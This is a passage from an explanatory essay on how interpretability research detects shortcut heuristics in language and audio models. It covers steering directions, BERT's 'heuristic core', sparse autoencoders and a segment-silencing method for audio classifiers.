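To connect a shortcut to a part of a network, researchers find a component or pattern of activity that accompanies it, then remove or change that part and see whether the behaviour changes. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the patterns that represent validity and plausibility. They averaged a model's internal activity over arguments it called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a direction v in the space of possible activity. They calculated a second direction u in the same way from statements that the model called true or false. The overlap between the two is their cosine similarity,

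(v · u)/(|v| |u|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the two main models, the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, while the validity direction had little similarity to the directions for two unrelated concepts. Across ten models and several prompts, greater similarity between validity and plausibility went with a larger content effect. Adding the plausibility direction changed judgements of validity, and adding the validity direction changed judgements of plausibility. This method is the closest internal equivalent of a heuristic elicitation design, because it measures the target attribute and the suspected heuristic attribute separately in the same model.

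The researchers then steered the models away from activity associated with judging plausibility. In Qwen2.5-32B this cut the content effect from 35 points to 7 and left accuracy almost unchanged. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because having models reason first reduced the content effect without reducing the overlap. Steering also worked best in late layers, close to the answer. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the similar meanings of the answer words "valid" and "true".

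A shortcut can also depend on components that the network needs for other purposes. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, studied word matching in BERT, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues' HANS test had exposed. They repeatedly removed half of BERT's components, searching for smaller networks that made nearly the same predictions as the full model. All 12 networks scored within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary test data. But on one type of conflict item, such as whether "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The actor ran", their accuracy ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. With 70 percent of the components removed, the networks relied almost entirely on shortcuts and still scored about 75 percent on the ordinary data.

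All of the smaller networks shared nine attention heads, which are components that pass information between words. Four of these heads linked words that occur in both sentences, as word matching requires. Removing the nine heads, which the researchers call the "heuristic core", made the full model much worse on the conflict items, because the parts that handle grammar build on what those heads produce. So finding the parts responsible for a shortcut doesn't necessarily provide a way to get rid of it.

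Internal evidence can also help to separate recall from substitution. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 statements that a model had completed correctly and that researchers had used to study how it recalls facts. They found that 510 of the answers probably relied on simple cues, such as a Swedish-sounding name for someone born in Sweden. To study cue-based answers separately from recall, they invented people whom no model could have read about. Recalling facts depended heavily on the middle layers, whereas guesses and cue-based answers depended more on late layers at the last word. Similar tests on altered puzzles might show whether a model has recalled the old solution or judged an easier attribute.

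### Features without names

All these researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to reduce that need. They are networks that describe another model's internal activity h as a combination of many features,

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + ... + aₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction and most of the a's are zero for any one input. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "gender" or "profession". A shortcut that nobody suspected might appear in the list.

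Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, review one success, in which strengthening features related to text-search patterns improved a model's code. They also describe several failures. The features that an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case, a feature for refusing requests identified in chat conversations failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Changing a feature can also have different effects on similar inputs.

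Their example of a translation model shows why shifted data cause trouble. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a component that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" behave identically. Someone who examines the component on those data can't tell whether the model infers gender from profession. As with the stars and moons, the remedy is to test examples in which only one of the two is present, such as female doctors.

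Researchers can sometimes find an unsuspected cue without access to a model's internals. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method that silences short segments of a recording and records the classifier's output to find which segments affect the prediction most. Six audio-language models describe these segments in words, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur within a class. The method keeps the recurring descriptions on which at least three of the six models agree.

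To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which one sound always accompanied another. Four of the five classifiers became significantly less accurate when the accompanying sound was absent.

| Target and accompanying sound | Did the classifier learn the shortcut? | Did the method name it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Yes | Yes |
| Car and male speech | Yes | Yes |
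| Liquid and female speech | Yes | Yes, as "speaking" |
| Bird and wind | Yes | No, only "continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | No | No |

The method thus named three of the four learned shortcuts and raised no false alarm about the clock. It also never named the accompanying sound for classifiers trained without it. But the dog and clock pair was the only case in which the sound was present and the classifier didn't rely on it, so the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. The method also produced some unexpected descriptions, such as "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter. The "explosion" was a misidentified burst of applause, but the beeps may have come from music in the recordings, which the classifier might have used. Someone who didn't know how the researchers had built the data would have had to investigate each description.

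Internal access therefore makes it easier to guess the stand-in, but doesn't remove the need to guess. Researchers can use it to find candidates that nobody had thought of and to test a suspected stand-in by changing it directly. A person or another model still has to work out what an unnamed feature represents, and may describe it too vaguely, as happened with the wind.

Some methods can correct errors without identifying their cause. Sakib and colleagues' method uses only how a model's preference develops across layers, so it works without anyone identifying gender as the misleading cue. It corrected 17.7 percent of the model's errors and made 1.3 percent of its correct answers wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent. But the researchers had to suspect gender and swap the gendered words to find out that the model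 still relied on gender so often.
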